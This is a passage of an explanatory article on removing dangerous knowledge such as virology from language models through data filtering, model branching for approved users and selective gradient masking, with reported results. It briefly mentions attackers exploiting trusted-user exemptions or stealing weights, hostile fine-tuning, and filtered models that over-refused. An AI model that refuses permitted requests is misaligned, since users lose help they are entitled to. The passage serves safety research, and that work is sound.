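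Before Wei's post, O'Brien had already welcomed Anthropic's August results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* as similar to his own, but he found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. The companies use much larger models than he does and judge success differently, so the results could differ without anyone having made a mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is consistent with the contrast between biology and toxicity described earlier, although Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by filtering out discussion of AI. The conclusion is awkward for developers because legitimate users also lose the most when broad domains are filtered.

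### Giving different users different knowledge

A developer can pretrain a model on filtered data, copy it, and train the copy on the removed text. The developer then releases the original to the public and offers the copy to approved users, such as vaccine researchers. Roland and colleagues call this model branching. It avoids a second full pretraining run, but the developer still has to run an extra model for each restricted subject, even if few people use it.

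Branching also lets the developer teach the approved version virology before its safety training, so its refusals don't have to depend on virology being unfamiliar. The public version stays filtered and gets its own safety training. Results from the protein models in the last section suggest that a model can learn a subject late without spoiling later post-training, although those models weren't trained to refuse requests.

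Another option is to keep the subject in a restricted database and let the model search it only for approved users. This requires no second model, and the developer can correct the database or withdraw access at any time. The filtered model must be able to use the text it retrieves, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it could use supplied text, at least on easy questions. But the same model would have to use a passage about a virus to help one user and refuse to discuss that virus with another, and nobody has tested whether refusal training on a removed subject can teach a model to do both.

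Both arrangements depend on approving the right people. Anthropic says the ways an attacker might get sustained help from its models include exploiting exemptions for trusted users and stealing the weights, though it considers these unlikely to succeed given its safeguards.

### Putting the subject where it can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the subject but makes the knowledge removable. Before pretraining, they set aside a small part of every layer for the subject. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in each layer's other main component. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

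| Text | What happens during training | Reserved weights learn | Other weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | The whole model reads it, but the software discards all updates to the other weights | Yes | No |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The software switches the reserved weights off | No | Yes |
| Everything else | Ordinary training | Yes | Yes |

The training described in the second row prepares the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

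The main advantage over filtering comes from the third row, which includes any text on the subject that the classifier missed. A filtered model learns from that text. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already encode much of the subject, so they tend to absorb the missed text as well. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which weights each kind of text changed most when they applied no masking, and found that text on the subject mainly changed the reserved weights.

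They estimated how much still leaks into the rest of the model in an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to delete. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish:

> leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

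A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is promising, but those models are tiny.

A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject. The researchers compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with 5% less computing power. The ideal is a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

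| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged knowledge of related sciences much less than the strict filter did, but it had a 5% penalty on general knowledge. The filters have negative penalties there because the researchers kept the amount of training constant, so the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects.

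The method has no such advantage when the labels are perfect. In the Spanish experiment, a filter that caught everything removed about as much Spanish ability and preserved more English. The method is therefore most attractive for subjects that are hard to label, which probably include most dangerous ones. It withstood hostile fine-tuning on biology for exactly as long as the strict filter did.

In principle, one training run also produces both models that an approved-user scheme needs, since the developer can keep a copy with the reserved weights intact. With the settings in the table, however, that full version was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, so the public version retained more biology.

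Roland and colleagues developed this idea into a set of removable modules, one for each restricted subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on whichever modules a user is entitled to. One training run replaced five separate filtered models and gave closely matching results.

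### Would such a model behave well on the deleted subject?

Nobody seems to have tried to align one of these models on the subject removed from it. Shilov and colleagues judged their method by how well the models predicted text, and they consider the models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. Models that small would also make poor assistants.

Unlike filtering, the method lets developers do the safety training before they remove the knowledge. A developer could teach the model virology, train it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones while it still understands them, and then delete the virology. That would answer Jeff Wu's objection to sheltering a model, if the good behaviour remains after the deletion. But refusals learned on virology questions could come to depend on the reserved weights, which respond most to virology, and deleting those weights might remove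 the refusals too.

Training after the deletion avoids that risk but brings back the original problem. The remaining weights have learned nothing from the labelled documents, so the model should resemble one trained with document filtering, the kind that over-refused in Rathi and Radford's experiment with written refusals. Comparing the two orders directly would require a model large enough to hold a conversation, and Roland and colleagues have already trained modular models of up to 5 billion parameters.
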